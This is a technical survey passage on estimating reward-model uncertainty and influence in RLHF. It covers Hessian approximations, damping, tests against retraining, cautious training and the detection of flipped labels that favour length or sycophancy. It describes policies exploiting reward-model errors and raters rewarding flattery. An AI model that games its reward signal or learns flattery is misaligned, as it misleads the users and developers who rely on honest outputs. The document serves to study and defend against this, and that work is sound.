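Gauthier and colleagues first tested the correction with a linear reward model and 50-dimensional actions, of which only three dimensions affected true value. Under standard training, the policy increasingly exploited the other 47 dimensions, and its true value fell. With the correction, the policy ended close to the optimum. In a second test, which used a small neural network as the reward model and five random seeds, again only the corrected policy came close to the optimum. Both tests supplied the true value to the correction, so they show what it can do when the reward model's errors are known but don't test whether it can find those errors.

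Two other remedies also largely eliminated the collapse under standard training in the second test. One was widening the layers from 32 units to 256. The other was keeping all past training data instead of only the 50 most recent examples, which brought the policy near the optimum. The Hessian had a negative eigenvalue at all 81 points the researchers checked, which violates the convexity assumption behind the derivation. Even so, the corrections with and without the inverse Hessian pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96.

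For the language model test, Gauthier and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 steps, each time fine-tuning it on the best of eight short responses. A frozen copy of the same model supplied the preference labels. Another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, then judged the trained models' answers to the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Excluding ties, the version that used the frozen model's preferences in its correction beat standard training in 63.2% of comparisons. The version that estimated the errors from successive reward models did so in 54.6%, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties.

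The first result is weaker evidence than it appears. The frozen model was the policy's starting point, and its "preference" was based on the probability it assigned to each response. The correction therefore favored responses that were likely under the starting model, much as a KL penalty would, but the experiment didn't compare the two. The judge's instructions also penalized confident falsehoods, which favors evasive answers. In one example, the corrected model declined to complete the name of the United Arab Emirates, which the standard model completed correctly. The correction in the second result doesn't use the frozen model, but there was only one training run per method, so the small advantage could be chance variation between runs.

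### Filtering, asking for labels and abstaining

A penalty steers the policy away from uncertain responses. Developers who only want to avoid learning from unreliable scores can instead filter those responses out of the training batch. In best-of-n, a filter picks the highest-scoring response among those whose standard deviation is below a limit. Filtering avoids converting uncertainty into reward points, but it creates a sharp cutoff. With a limit of 1, a response with a standard deviation of 0.99 competes at its full score, while one with 1.01 is excluded. A filter can also remove most responses to difficult or unusual prompts, which leaves the policy to train mainly on easy ones.

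Asking for more labels reduces the uncertainty instead of only adjusting scores for it. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pair of responses whose feature difference $d$ has the largest value of $\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d}$, since the existing data cover that comparison least. In the earlier example, response B scored 2.4 with a standard deviation of 2.20. One label on a pair that differs by three units in B's feature would reduce the standard deviation to 1.88. If the fitted weight stayed the same, nine such labels would be enough to put B ahead of A when each score is reduced by one standard deviation. A label on a pair that differs only in A's feature would not reduce B's standard deviation. The labels can come from people or from a stronger judge model, but they reduce only epistemic uncertainty.

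Developers can also have the grader abstain, or express no preference, when a score difference is small compared with its uncertainty. B leads A by 0.4 points, but the difference has a standard deviation of 2.30, so an abstaining grader would treat the two as tied, whereas a penalty would favor A. Abstaining suits cases where the developer has no reason to think the uncertain response is worse. However, a reward of zero is not neutral under the Bradley–Terry model. If typical responses to a prompt score −3, giving zero to every uncertain response would train the model to produce responses the grader is uncertain about. Giving those responses the prompt's average score is a safer default.

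### The cost of caution

Caution suppresses unfamiliar responses that are good as well as those that are overrated. Suppose a familiar response scores 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, an unfamiliar one scores 3.0 with a standard deviation of 1.5, and both scores are correct. Subtracting one standard deviation gives 1.7 and 1.5, so the policy learns to prefer the worse response. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee allows for this because the loss it permits grows with the uncertainty about the best policy.

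How often this happens depends on how many uncertain scores are wrong. Suppose unfamiliar responses that score 3.0 are really worth either 3.0 or 0. Choosing a response worth 2.0 instead is better on average only if more than a third of them are worth 0. That share is likely to rise during training as the policy finds more of the reward model's errors, so a level of caution that is too high at the start may be too low later.

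Banerjee and Gopalan measured the cost in a small experiment. They trained ten reward heads on a shared 2-billion-parameter model and used them to train GPT-2, an early language model, to continue the openings of film reviews. For each reward head, they trained four policies with the variance-weighted KL penalty and four with an ordinary one, and tuned the penalties so that both groups moved equally far from the original model. A larger reward model then judged the results:

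| | Mean score | Variance across policies |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-2 | 0.19 | 0.002 |
| Cautious training | 0.22 | 0.012 |
| Ordinary training | 0.34 | 0.06 |

The cautious policies gained 0.03 points on average, about a fifth of the 0.15 gained by the ordinary ones, but their results were more consistent. Whether that made training safer depends on which failures matter. If the scores in each group were roughly normally distributed, about 39% of cautious policies would fall below the original model's average, compared with 27% of ordinary ones. Severe failures would be rarer, with about 2% of cautious policies scoring below zero, compared with 8% of ordinary ones.

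This drawback can also persist, because a policy that avoids unfamiliar responses generates none for raters to label. The scores of those responses stay uncertain and the penalty remains, even if raters would have liked them. When developers can collect new comparisons, Zhu and colleagues instead recommend methods that seek out poorly covered responses. Developers can combine the two approaches by sampling unfamiliar responses for labeling and withholding reward for them until the labels arrive.

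## Where the approximations break down

Influence-based and Bayesian estimates both use the inverse Hessian, which nobody can compute exactly for a large reward model. Developers use an approximation that takes less computation, so the uncertainty they calculate differs from the one the formula defines. The formula also assumes, for example, that training reached a single minimum and that the labels are right on average. More computing power can reduce the error from the approximation, but not the error from false assumptions.

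### From the exact Hessian to gradient similarity

The Hessian of a reward model with 8 billion parameters has $6.4 \times 10^{19}$ entries. Researchers simplify the problem in several steps, and each step discards some information about how tightly the data constrain the parameters.

Most methods begin by replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. Let $\Delta$ be the score difference for a preference pair, $g$ its gradient with respect to the parameters, and $p$ the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The Hessian of the pair's loss is

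$$\nabla^2 \ell = p(1-p)\,g g^\top - (1-p)\,\nabla^2\Delta$$

The Gauss–Newton matrix keeps the first term and drops the second, which comes from the curvature of the network. The first term has no negative eigenvalues, whereas the full Hessian of a partly trained network can have many. For a linear head, $\nabla^2\Delta$ is zero, so the approximation is exact. For deep networks, *Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) notes that the dropped term vanishes when the model predicts every training label almost perfectly. Reward models rarely do, because raters disagree, but the dropped terms of similar pairs tend to cancel if the model's probabilities are right.

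Another step ignores interactions between layers. Developers keep only the blocks of the matrix that relate a layer's weights to each other, and invert each block separately. This can hide a gap in the data. Suppose every training pair has equal gradients in two weights from different layers, and the pairs together give the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10 & 10 \\ 10 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$$

The data then constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. With damping of 1, a familiar response with gradient $(1, 1)$ has a Bayesian standard deviation of 0.31, and an unfamiliar one with gradient $(1, -1)$ has 1.41. Without the off-diagonal entries, both have a standard deviation of 0.43.

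Even one layer's block is too large to store. A 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix has a block with about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) uses the fact that such a layer's gradient consists of products of an input activation $a$ and an output gradient $\delta$. It replaces the average of a product with the product of two averages:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big] \approx \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big]$$

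The symbol $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product, which multiplies each entry of one matrix by the whole other matrix. K-FAC needs only two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices for this layer, but it ignores any dependence between activations and gradients. For a layer with a single weight, suppose half the training examples have $a = 2$ and $\delta = 0$, and the other half have $a = 0$ and $\delta = 2$. The product $a\delta$ is always zero, so no example constrains the weight and the true curvature is zero. K-FAC multiplies the mean of $a^2$ by the mean of $\delta^2$ and gets $2 \times 2 = 4$, which wrongly implies that the data constrain the weight.

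Eigenvalue-corrected K-FAC (EK-FAC) keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but measures the average squared gradient along each one, which gives the correct value of zero here. In larger layers the eigenvectors can also be wrong, and EK-FAC doesn't correct them. Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC in 2023 to study a language model with about 50 billion parameters, and researchers now often use it as the baseline for new methods. With preference pairs, developers need to fit the factors to the differences within pairs, because fitting them to individual responses makes directions that cancel in every pair look well covered by the data.

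Storing the training gradients is a further problem. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, calculate that a single gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes. Their method projects each gradient onto a limited number of directions and then stores each coordinate as one bit. To choose the candidate directions, it ranks them by

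$$\frac{h_j}{h_j + \lambda}$$

where $h_j$ is the curvature along direction $j$ and $\lambda$ is the damping. This is a sensible choice for tracing a prediction to training examples, because directions with little curvature contain little of the training gradients. For estimating uncertainty it tends to discard the directions that matter most. In the earlier example with two responses, the comparisons gave a curvature of 7.86 for feature 1 and 0.86 for feature 2. With $\lambda = 1$, the ratios are 0.89 and 0.46, so a projection onto one direction would keep feature 1. Response B, which relies entirely on feature 2, would then have a standard deviation of 0 instead of 2.20.

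Developers can also calculate gradients only for a model's adapters or its last layer. The effect on the Bayesian variance follows from an equivalent way of writing it:

$$g^\top H^{-1} g = \max_{w} \frac{(g^\top w)^2}{w^\top H w}$$

Here $w$ is a possible change to the parameters. The numerator is the squared change in the score, and the denominator measures how much $w$ raises the training loss. Restricting $w$ to some of the weights can lower the maximum but never raise it. Leaving out uncertain weights therefore lowers the estimate, and so does projecting onto fewer directions. Damping also lowers the estimate, because it increases the denominator.

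Plain gradient similarity replaces the Hessian with the identity matrix, as Gauthier and colleagues did in their steering correction. It can still identify related training examples, but a variance built from it can rank responses backwards. The jackknife variance becomes

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,(z^\top d_i)^2$$

which grows with every comparison that varies along $z$. Response A, with forty supporting pairs, would get a standard deviation of 5.6, while response B, with four, would get 2.8.

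### How damping hides uncertainty

Because large networks have many directions with almost no curvature, developers nearly always add damping. Suppose the comparisons give a curvature of 100 along one direction of the parameters and 0.01 along another. One response has a gradient of length 1 along the well-covered direction, and another has a gradient of length 1 along the poorly covered one. Their standard deviations depend on the damping as follows:

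| Damping | Bayesian, well covered | Bayesian, poorly covered | Jackknife, well covered | Jackknife, poorly covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10.0 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Without damping, the poorly covered response is 100 times as uncertain as the well-covered one. Damping of 1 cuts this ratio to 10 in the Bayesian estimates and makes the two jackknife estimates equal. With damping of 10, the jackknife makes the poorly covered response look nine times as certain as the well-covered one. The jackknife estimate for the well-covered response hardly changes, so a developer who checks only well-covered responses would not notice the problem.

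Typical damping values can have a large effect because researchers often apply them to the average loss, whereas the formulas here use the total. A damping of 0.001 on the average loss over 100,000 preference pairs equals 100 on the total. A pair whose members differ by one unit adds at most 0.25 to the curvature in its direction, so this damping has the same effect as at least 400 such pairs in every direction, including those that no pair covers.

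Iterative methods can add damping without anyone choosing it. Koh and Liang's approach approximates $H^{-1}g$ through repeated multiplication, which can take thousands of steps to converge. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, show that stopping after $J$ steps of size $\alpha$ is roughly equivalent to extra damping of

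$$\frac{1}{\alpha J}$$

The largest curvature limits the step size. If that curvature is 100 and the step size is 0.005, stopping after 200 steps adds damping of about 1. Reducing the damping to 0.01, the curvature of the poorly covered direction in the table, would take 20,000 steps.

### Tests against retraining

Researchers usually test influence estimates by removing training data, retraining the model and comparing the actual changes with the predicted ones. Koh and Liang found close agreement for logistic regression. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) found much weaker agreement for many deep networks.

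They began with a small iris-classification network whose Hessian they could compute exactly. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, and 0.51 without it. Because the Hessian was exact, most of the loss in accuracy came from the first-order formula, although the network without weight decay also needed damping. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 reduced the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

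For larger image classifiers, Basu and colleagues took the 40 training images with the most estimated influence on a test image and retrained the model without each one in turn. For the test image with the highest loss, the rank correlation between estimated and actual influence was 0.87 for a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and 0.22 for ResNet-50, a much deeper network. Weight decay didn't always improve the correlation. ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, reached 0.42 with weight decay and 0.69 without it.

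On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images, the correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. But the retraining results were unreliable there too, since training the original model for two more epochs, with no images removed, lowered the loss on one test image by 0.679. A poor correlation can therefore come from noise in the retraining as well as errors in the influence estimate. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the fragility experiments in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*. Hong and colleagues cite this work as attributing part of the effect to the design of the evaluation.

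Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between influence estimates and retraining into five parts:

- The warm-start gap arises because influence functions describe changes near the trained weights, while retraining from scratch can end somewhere else.
- The proximity gap comes from damping, which keeps the parameters close to their trained values.
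- The non-convergence gap arises when training stopped before reaching a minimum, so that further training changes the model even with no data removed.
- Linearization error comes from using a straight-line approximation to the effect of removing an example.
- Solver error comes from approximating the inverse Hessian.

For each of several models, one random training example was deleted at a time, 20 times, and each part was measured by how much it changed the network's outputs. All five parts were small for logistic regression, but the first three dominated in neural networks.

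Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions approximate what they call the proximal Bregman response function, rather than the effect of leave-one-out retraining. This function gives the parameters that result from increasing the loss on one example while keeping the network's other predictions, and its parameters, close to their current values. For five networks trained on handwritten digits, the rank correlations of influence estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.99 with this quantity and from −0.08 to 0.12 with retraining from scratch.

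This result is reassuring for someone looking for mislabeled examples, since answering the modified question still identifies examples that strongly influence the model. But a developer estimating uncertainty wants to know how different the score might have been after fresh training on other data, and the modified question keeps the model near its current predictions. For that purpose, the first three gaps are also errors, and faster or more exact solvers don't remove them.

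### Better approximations

Later tests remove many examples at once, which produces larger effects than removing one. A common measure is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, each often half the full set, and retrain on each one with several seeds. They predict each subset's result by adding up the influences of its examples. The score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual results, so a perfect method gets 1.

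Hong and colleagues used this measure to find which approximation worsens predictions most. They trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. More accurate Hessians consistently gave better predictions. The exact Hessian and the Gauss–Newton matrix did best, followed by separate layer blocks, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The following table shows each step's share of the total deterioration from the exact Hessian to K-FAC in an eight-layer network.

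| Step | Share of matrix error, 10 epochs | Share of lost score, 10 epochs | Share of matrix error, 1,000 epochs | Share of lost score, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss–Newton | 4% | 72% | under 0.1% | 5% |
| Gauss–Newton to layer blocks | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Layer blocks to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

The size of the matrix error poorly predicts its effect. Early in training, the Gauss–Newton step adds almost no matrix error but accounts for most of the lost score. After 1,000 epochs, ignoring interactions between layers does the most harm. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) derives an error bound for EK-FAC that depends only on its eigenvalues and assumes its eigenvectors are correct. Hong and colleagues found that the eigenvectors drift further from the true ones as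 networks get deeper, so the bound omits a source of error that grows with depth.

Wang and colleagues improve on EK-FAC by using it as the starting point for an iterative method, which then needs only a few hundred steps. In many of their settings, the linear datamodeling score was around 0.5 for a single model and often reached 0.6 after averaging over models trained with different seeds. The gain was largest for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where averaging with the new method gave 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. They also tested the method on GPT-2, fine-tuning 1,000 models to measure the true effects. Limiting the calculation to high-curvature directions made the predictions worse, so poorly covered directions matter even for tracing predictions.

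Bayesian influence functions avoid inverting the Hessian altogether. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, sample many sets of weights near the trained ones by taking noisy training steps, with a pull back toward the starting point. The influence of training example $i$ on a quantity $\phi$ is then

$$-\mathrm{Cov}\big(\ell_i(w),\, \phi(w)\big)$$

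where $w$ varies over the samples. If the loss on a training example tends to rise and fall together with the loss on a test example, then giving the training example more weight should lower the test loss. The method captures curvature that a first-order formula misses and works for any type of layer. Kreer and colleagues report that it predicts retraining as well as the best classical approximations. The samples would also give a variance for a score directly, but it would depend on the strength of the pull, which has the same role as damping. Kreer and colleagues acknowledge that sampling around a deep network's weights can be biased, and that they lack a rigorous way to choose the pull.

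Evidence from retraining becomes scarce as models grow. Heo, Rosser and Kim tested their compressed gradients against retraining on GPT-2. With 96 kilobytes per example, their method predicted the results of retraining better than rival compression methods did with 1,536 kilobytes. For models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters, retraining would have taken too much computation, so they measured only how well the compressed rankings matched those of EK-FAC. That agreement doesn't show whether EK-FAC is accurate at that size.

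Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the training examples ranked most influential contain what the model learned from. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models on the same text without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. For test sentences that only the first model handled correctly, they checked how many of the ten training sentences ranked most influential contained the removed pattern or fact. The share reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but was at most 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", which a simple keyword search found every time. For facts, the share was at most 35%. K-FAC was the most consistent ranking method, and plain gradient similarity was the weakest.

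Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For a fact linking two names, 66% of the top sentences that K-FAC found in Wikipedia mentioned only one of the names. Sindlinger and colleagues used a single training seed, so they could not measure how much the rankings vary between runs.

### Ranking examples and estimating variance

These experiments all test whether influence functions can rank training examples or predict the effect of removing them, not whether they can estimate the variance of a score. The direct evidence on variance includes Lu and colleagues' tests on unfamiliar images and Jain and Bates' finding that influence-based estimates were about ten times smaller than those from dropout.

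An approximation can rank influences correctly and still give an inaccurate variance. If it makes every influence ten times too small, the ranking doesn't change, but the standard deviation is also ten times too small. Sindlinger and colleagues divide out the length of each gradient before ranking. This is harmless for their purpose, but it removes information needed to calculate a variance. Errors in directions that no training pair covers also leave the ranking unchanged, because no pair has any influence there.

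A variance also depends on how influences combine. A bootstrap sample leaves out about 37% of the training pairs, while the infinitesimal jackknife adds up the predicted effects of all these changes. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* why such sums underestimate the effect of removing a group of similar examples. For instance, a reward model with one feature, a prior strength of 1 and four training pairs that all favor more of the feature has a fitted weight of 1.04. Removing all four pairs returns the weight to 0, but adding their four influences predicts a weight of 0.45. Bae and colleagues also found that linearization error rose sharply when they removed more examples.

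### Unfinished training and separate minima

The influence formula assumes that training has reached a point where the gradient of the loss is zero. Developers often stop before then to save computation or prevent overfitting. The fitted weights then depend on when training stopped, which the formula leaves out. This omission was the largest of the five sources of error in Bae and colleagues' test of a two-layer language model trained for ten epochs.

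Deep networks can also have several separate minima. Suppose the training loss on $n$ examples is $n(w^2-1)^2$, and the score of a new response is $w$. The data determine the size of $w$ but not its sign. At $w = 1$ the curvature is $8n$, so with 100 examples the Bayesian standard deviation is 0.035. But if half of all training runs ended at $w = -1$, the standard deviation across runs would be 1. More data would shrink the local estimate without reducing the disagreement between runs. A better inverse Hessian doesn't help, because the curvature at one minimum gives no information about the other, but a deep ensemble can reveal the disagreement.

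### Linear approximations far from the data

Most of these methods convert uncertainty about the weights into uncertainty about a score by treating the score as a linear function of the weights. This is reasonable for small changes to familiar responses, but it can fail where a network behaves differently than it does on the training data.

A common type of hidden unit outputs zero unless its input is positive. Suppose a reward model multiplies such a unit's output by 5, and the unit's input for a new response is −0.1 with a standard deviation of 1. At the fitted weights, the unit is off and the gradient through it is zero, so the linear method assigns it no uncertainty. But the input has a 46% chance of being positive, and the unit's contribution to the score has a standard deviation of about 2.7. Running the network with sampled weights would capture this if the samples come from a good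 approximation to the uncertainty in the weights.

### Feature collapse

A frozen backbone sometimes gives two different responses the same features, which researchers call feature collapse. If a flawed response has the same features as a sound one, it also gets the same uncertainty estimate, whether that estimate comes from an ensemble with a shared backbone, the Bayesian variance, or the distance from the training data. The flawed response can therefore get a high score with low uncertainty.

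Partial collapse has a similar effect. In the earlier example, a response with a value of 3 on a feature that no training pair varied had a Bayesian standard deviation of 3. If the backbone shrinks that value to 0.1, the standard deviation falls to 0.1. The response now looks familiar, although the data still contain no evidence about the feature.

Training can cause this collapse because it does little to preserve differences that don't help predict the training labels. If raters never saw a factual error, accuracy may have little effect on the features. Methods that cover the whole network have an advantage here, because gradients from earlier layers can sometimes separate responses that look identical at the last layer. Developers can check for collapse by training a small classifier on the frozen features alone to distinguish sound responses from flawed ones. If it can't, no uncertainty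 estimate based on those features will either.

### Labels that are consistently wrong

The remaining assumption is that raters' preferences reflect what developers want. Suppose 70% of labels favor the more flattering of two answers, even though flattery makes answers worse and should have a weight of −0.5. Each training pair differs by one unit of flattery, and the prior strength is 1.

| Preference pairs | Fitted weight | Bayesian standard deviation | Weight minus one standard deviation | Error in standard deviations |
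|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 20 |
| 10,000 | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.83 | 62 |

More data moves the weight toward $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$, the value that best predicts the labels, and reduces the estimated uncertainty around it. A cautious developer who subtracts one standard deviation would give flattery almost no reward with 10 pairs, but almost the full reward with 10,000. The calculation is exact apart from rounding, so a more accurate Hessian wouldn't fix this.

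The other methods don't detect the error either. Bootstrap samples contain the same proportion of wrong labels, so ensemble members trained on them agree more and more as the data grow. Distance-based methods miss the error because flattering answers lie close to the training data. A model that predicts the variance of ratings can learn that raters disagree 70 to 30, but not that the majority is wrong. Conformal intervals are checked against further ratings from the same source, so they can reach their target coverage on biased ratings. Calibration also misses the error, because a model that gives the flattering answer a 70% chance of being preferred matches the raters perfectly.

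Developers can detect this kind of error only with evidence from outside the rating process, such as expert checks of the answers or measures of whether the advice worked. If this evidence shows that raters reward flattery, developers can correct the error by changing the labels or the raters' instructions.

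## Tests on labelled comparisons

Researchers can test influence and uncertainty estimates on comparisons whose labels they know. They can plant errors in the training labels and check whether an estimate finds them, or hold back labeled pairs and check whether uncertainty is higher where the reward model is wrong. Such tests cover three different tasks:

| Task | Question | Evidence on reward models |
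|---|---|---|
| Finding a bad training label | Did a rater mark the wrong response in this training pair? | Fairly good: planted errors and human checks of real labels |
| Explaining a score | Which training pairs caused this behavior? | Thin: one side effect traced and largely reversed by retraining |
| Flagging an unreliable score | Is the score of this new response likely to be wrong? | Mixed, and mostly from ordinary held-out pairs |

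Cautious training depends on flagging unreliable scores, and an uncertainty estimate that does well at the other tasks may still fail at this one. The score on an unfamiliar response can be unreliable even if every training label is right, and thousands of similar pairs can make the uncertainty low for a pair whose label is wrong.

### Ensemble disagreement and known errors

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) reported a discouraging result from an early test of ensembles, which used the human comparisons of summaries that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. All members of an ensemble started from the same pretrained language model, which had between 117 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Gleave and Irving gave each member a new, random final layer and its own resampled set of comparisons, then fine-tuned all its layers.

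Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its probabilities as the truth, because a single human label doesn't show how far a predicted probability is from the true one. They sampled labels from the probabilities of this model, the oracle labeler, and trained ensembles on a subset of comparisons with those labels. For each test comparison, they measured the error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and the uncertainty as the variance of the ensemble members' probabilities.

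The rank correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.25 for ensembles of three and at most 0.36 for ensembles of 42. If the two quantities were jointly normal, a correlation of 0.36 would mean that the more uncertain of two comparisons has the larger error 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The ensemble's probabilities were well calibrated on the human labels, but good calibration again gave little help in finding individual errors.

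Part of the shortfall is unavoidable, because an uncertainty estimate gives the typical size of an error, and an individual error can be small by chance even when the uncertainty is high. If errors are normally distributed and the logarithm of their variance has a standard deviation of 1 across comparisons, even the logarithm of the exact variance has a correlation of only about 0.4 with the logarithm of the squared error.

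Small ensembles add further noise. A variance estimated from three members has a relative error of about 100%, compared with 22% for 42 members, and this difference alone could explain the rise from 0.25 to 0.36. Little of this noise remains at 42 members, so adding more members of the same kind would probably help only slightly, although Gleave and Irving extrapolate that ensembles of thousands of models might be good enough.

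They also tested whether the uncertainty could help choose which comparisons to label. Starting from a model with 417 million parameters, they selected 4,096 comparisons, each time drawing 16 at random and labeling the one that a selection rule ranked highest. They tried three rules:

- The variance rule chose the comparison on which the ensemble members disagreed most.
- Thompson sampling picked a random member and followed its scores.
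- Uncertainty sampling chose the comparison with a predicted probability closest to 50%.

Over five training seeds, none of these did significantly better than random choice. Uncertainty sampling favors comparisons on which people themselves disagree, and labels for these carry little information. The variance rule should avoid this problem, and a similar rule saved labels in about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks in a 2017 study.

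Gleave and Irving suspect that shared pretraining makes the ensemble members too similar. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that models from different pretraining runs disagree more, which fits this explanation. However, the summaries may all have been about equally informative, in which case no selection rule could have helped much. The experiment also covered only one task and used models that are small by current standards.

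### Four methods compared

*RewardUQ* extends this kind of test to larger models and more methods. It compares an ensemble of heads on a frozen backbone, an ensemble of low-rank adapters, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian linear head. The researchers tuned the settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training pairs, and also trained the methods on two other datasets, with about 77,000 and 273,000 pairs. They tested every model on RewardBench, whose comparisons cover chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

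Each method gives a response a score $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which define the interval from $r - \beta u$ to $r + \beta u$. A comparison counts as confident if the intervals of the two responses don't overlap. The confident-and-wrong rate is the share of all comparisons that are confident but give the wrong response the higher score.

A model can bring this rate down to zero by giving every response a very wide interval. To prevent this from paying off, *RewardUQ* ranks models by a score that also rewards confident correct answers. If $a$ is the accuracy, $c$ the share of comparisons that are confident and right, and $w$ the share that are confident and wrong, the ranking score is

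$$\frac{c}{a + 0.2(1-a)} - \frac{w}{(1-a) + 0.2a}$$

The Bayesian linear head ranked highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads did better after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the method. The researchers used general-purpose Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions with up to 8 billion parameters that another team had trained as reward models on about 26 million preference pairs. Methods that freeze the backbone gained the most from the reward-trained versions, but on the general-purpose models they did worse than adapters and dropout, which also adjust the backbone.

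This finding partly reflects the ranking score, which rewards accuracy as well as useful uncertainty. Suppose a model is right on 80% of comparisons and is confident on half of its correct answers but only a tenth of its mistakes. Its uncertainty separates right answers from wrong ones well, but its ranking score is 0.42. A model with 90% accuracy and zero uncertainty everywhere would score 0.62, although its intervals would not help identify its mistakes. *RewardUQ* also reports the score's components separately, and attributes the advantage of reward-trained models to both higher accuracy and fewer confident errors.

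The width of the intervals also affects the comparison. The multiplier $\beta$ was 2 for the ensemble of heads and for dropout, but 0.5 for the Bayesian head. The results therefore compare the methods at their chosen settings, and don't isolate how well each one orders responses by uncertainty. That ordering matters most for a penalty during training, since developers can adjust the multiplier themselves.

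The ranking score improved less and less as models grew, because confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct answers rose. The researchers attribute this to overconfidence. The calibration error of the bounds also rose sharply for the ensemble of heads on the general-purpose 32-billion-parameter model. The study tested adapters and dropout only up to 4 billion parameters, so it doesn't establish how they compare at larger sizes.

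The researchers left out reinforcement learning because a policy's results depend on many training settings, which would make it hard to tell whether a difference came from the uncertainty estimates. The comparison therefore leaves open whether the best method on RewardBench would also produce the best policy.

### Disagreement without a measure of error

Banerjee and Gopalan measured how much reward models disagree but did not test whether disagreement predicts mistakes. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with one reward head on about 50,000 preference pairs, then attached nine more heads, froze the backbone and trained only the heads. On the preferred responses in four parts of RewardBench, the variance across the ten scores mostly lay between 3 and 14. Its mean was above 4 in each part, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 2 points. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 2-point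 difference between two responses means an 88% chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring one, so a spread of this size could greatly change the predicted preference.

Banerjee and Gopalan found that the heads also disagreed about the score difference between the preferred and rejected responses, so arbitrary constants don't explain all of the spread.

The size of the disagreement is hard to interpret, though. All ten heads were trained on the same pairs with the same frozen features, and the loss for a linear head has no separate minima. The heads can therefore differ only because training stopped early or because the data left some weights unconstrained. In both cases, the variance depends on the random starting weights as well as on the evidence in the comparisons.

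The ensemble ranked 95.6% of the ordinary chat pairs correctly but only 44.5% of the difficult ones, which is worse than guessing. Yet the mean variance was above 4 and the median above 3 in both parts. These lower bounds are too loose for a precise comparison, and do not show that the ensemble's members disagreed more on the difficult pairs, where the error rate was much higher.

### Finding bad training labels

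To find bad labels, developers need a small set of comparisons they trust. They can then use influence functions to estimate how each training pair affects the loss on the trusted set. For the linear head, the influence of training pair $i$ on this loss is

$$-\sum_j (1-p_i)(1-p_j)\, d_j^\top H^{-1} d_i$$

where $j$ runs over the trusted pairs. A positive value means that giving the training pair more weight would make predictions on the trusted pairs worse. This happens when the training label favors features that the trusted labels disfavor.

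The jackknife variance also uses influences, but it squares the influences of all training pairs on one new score, which removes the sign that separates helpful labels from harmful ones. Influences that detect bad labels well therefore don't necessarily give a good uncertainty estimate.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested the detector on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset, after flipping some labels to imitate biased raters. In one experiment, they flipped 6.56% of the labels to favor longer responses, and in another they flipped 4.17% to favor sycophantic ones, which flatter or agree with the user. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on each altered dataset and calculated the influence of each pair. The trusted sets contained 2,629 pairs with a concise preferred response for the length experiment and 171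 pairs with an objective one for the sycophancy experiment.

The influence method had an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. This area is the chance that a flipped label gets a more harmful influence value than an unflipped one. Detectors based on distance from the trusted pairs or on the reward model's uncertainty reached about 0.6. At the same false-alarm rate, the influence method found more of the flipped labels than GPT-4o did, by 5.3 percentage points for length and 14.8 for sycophancy.

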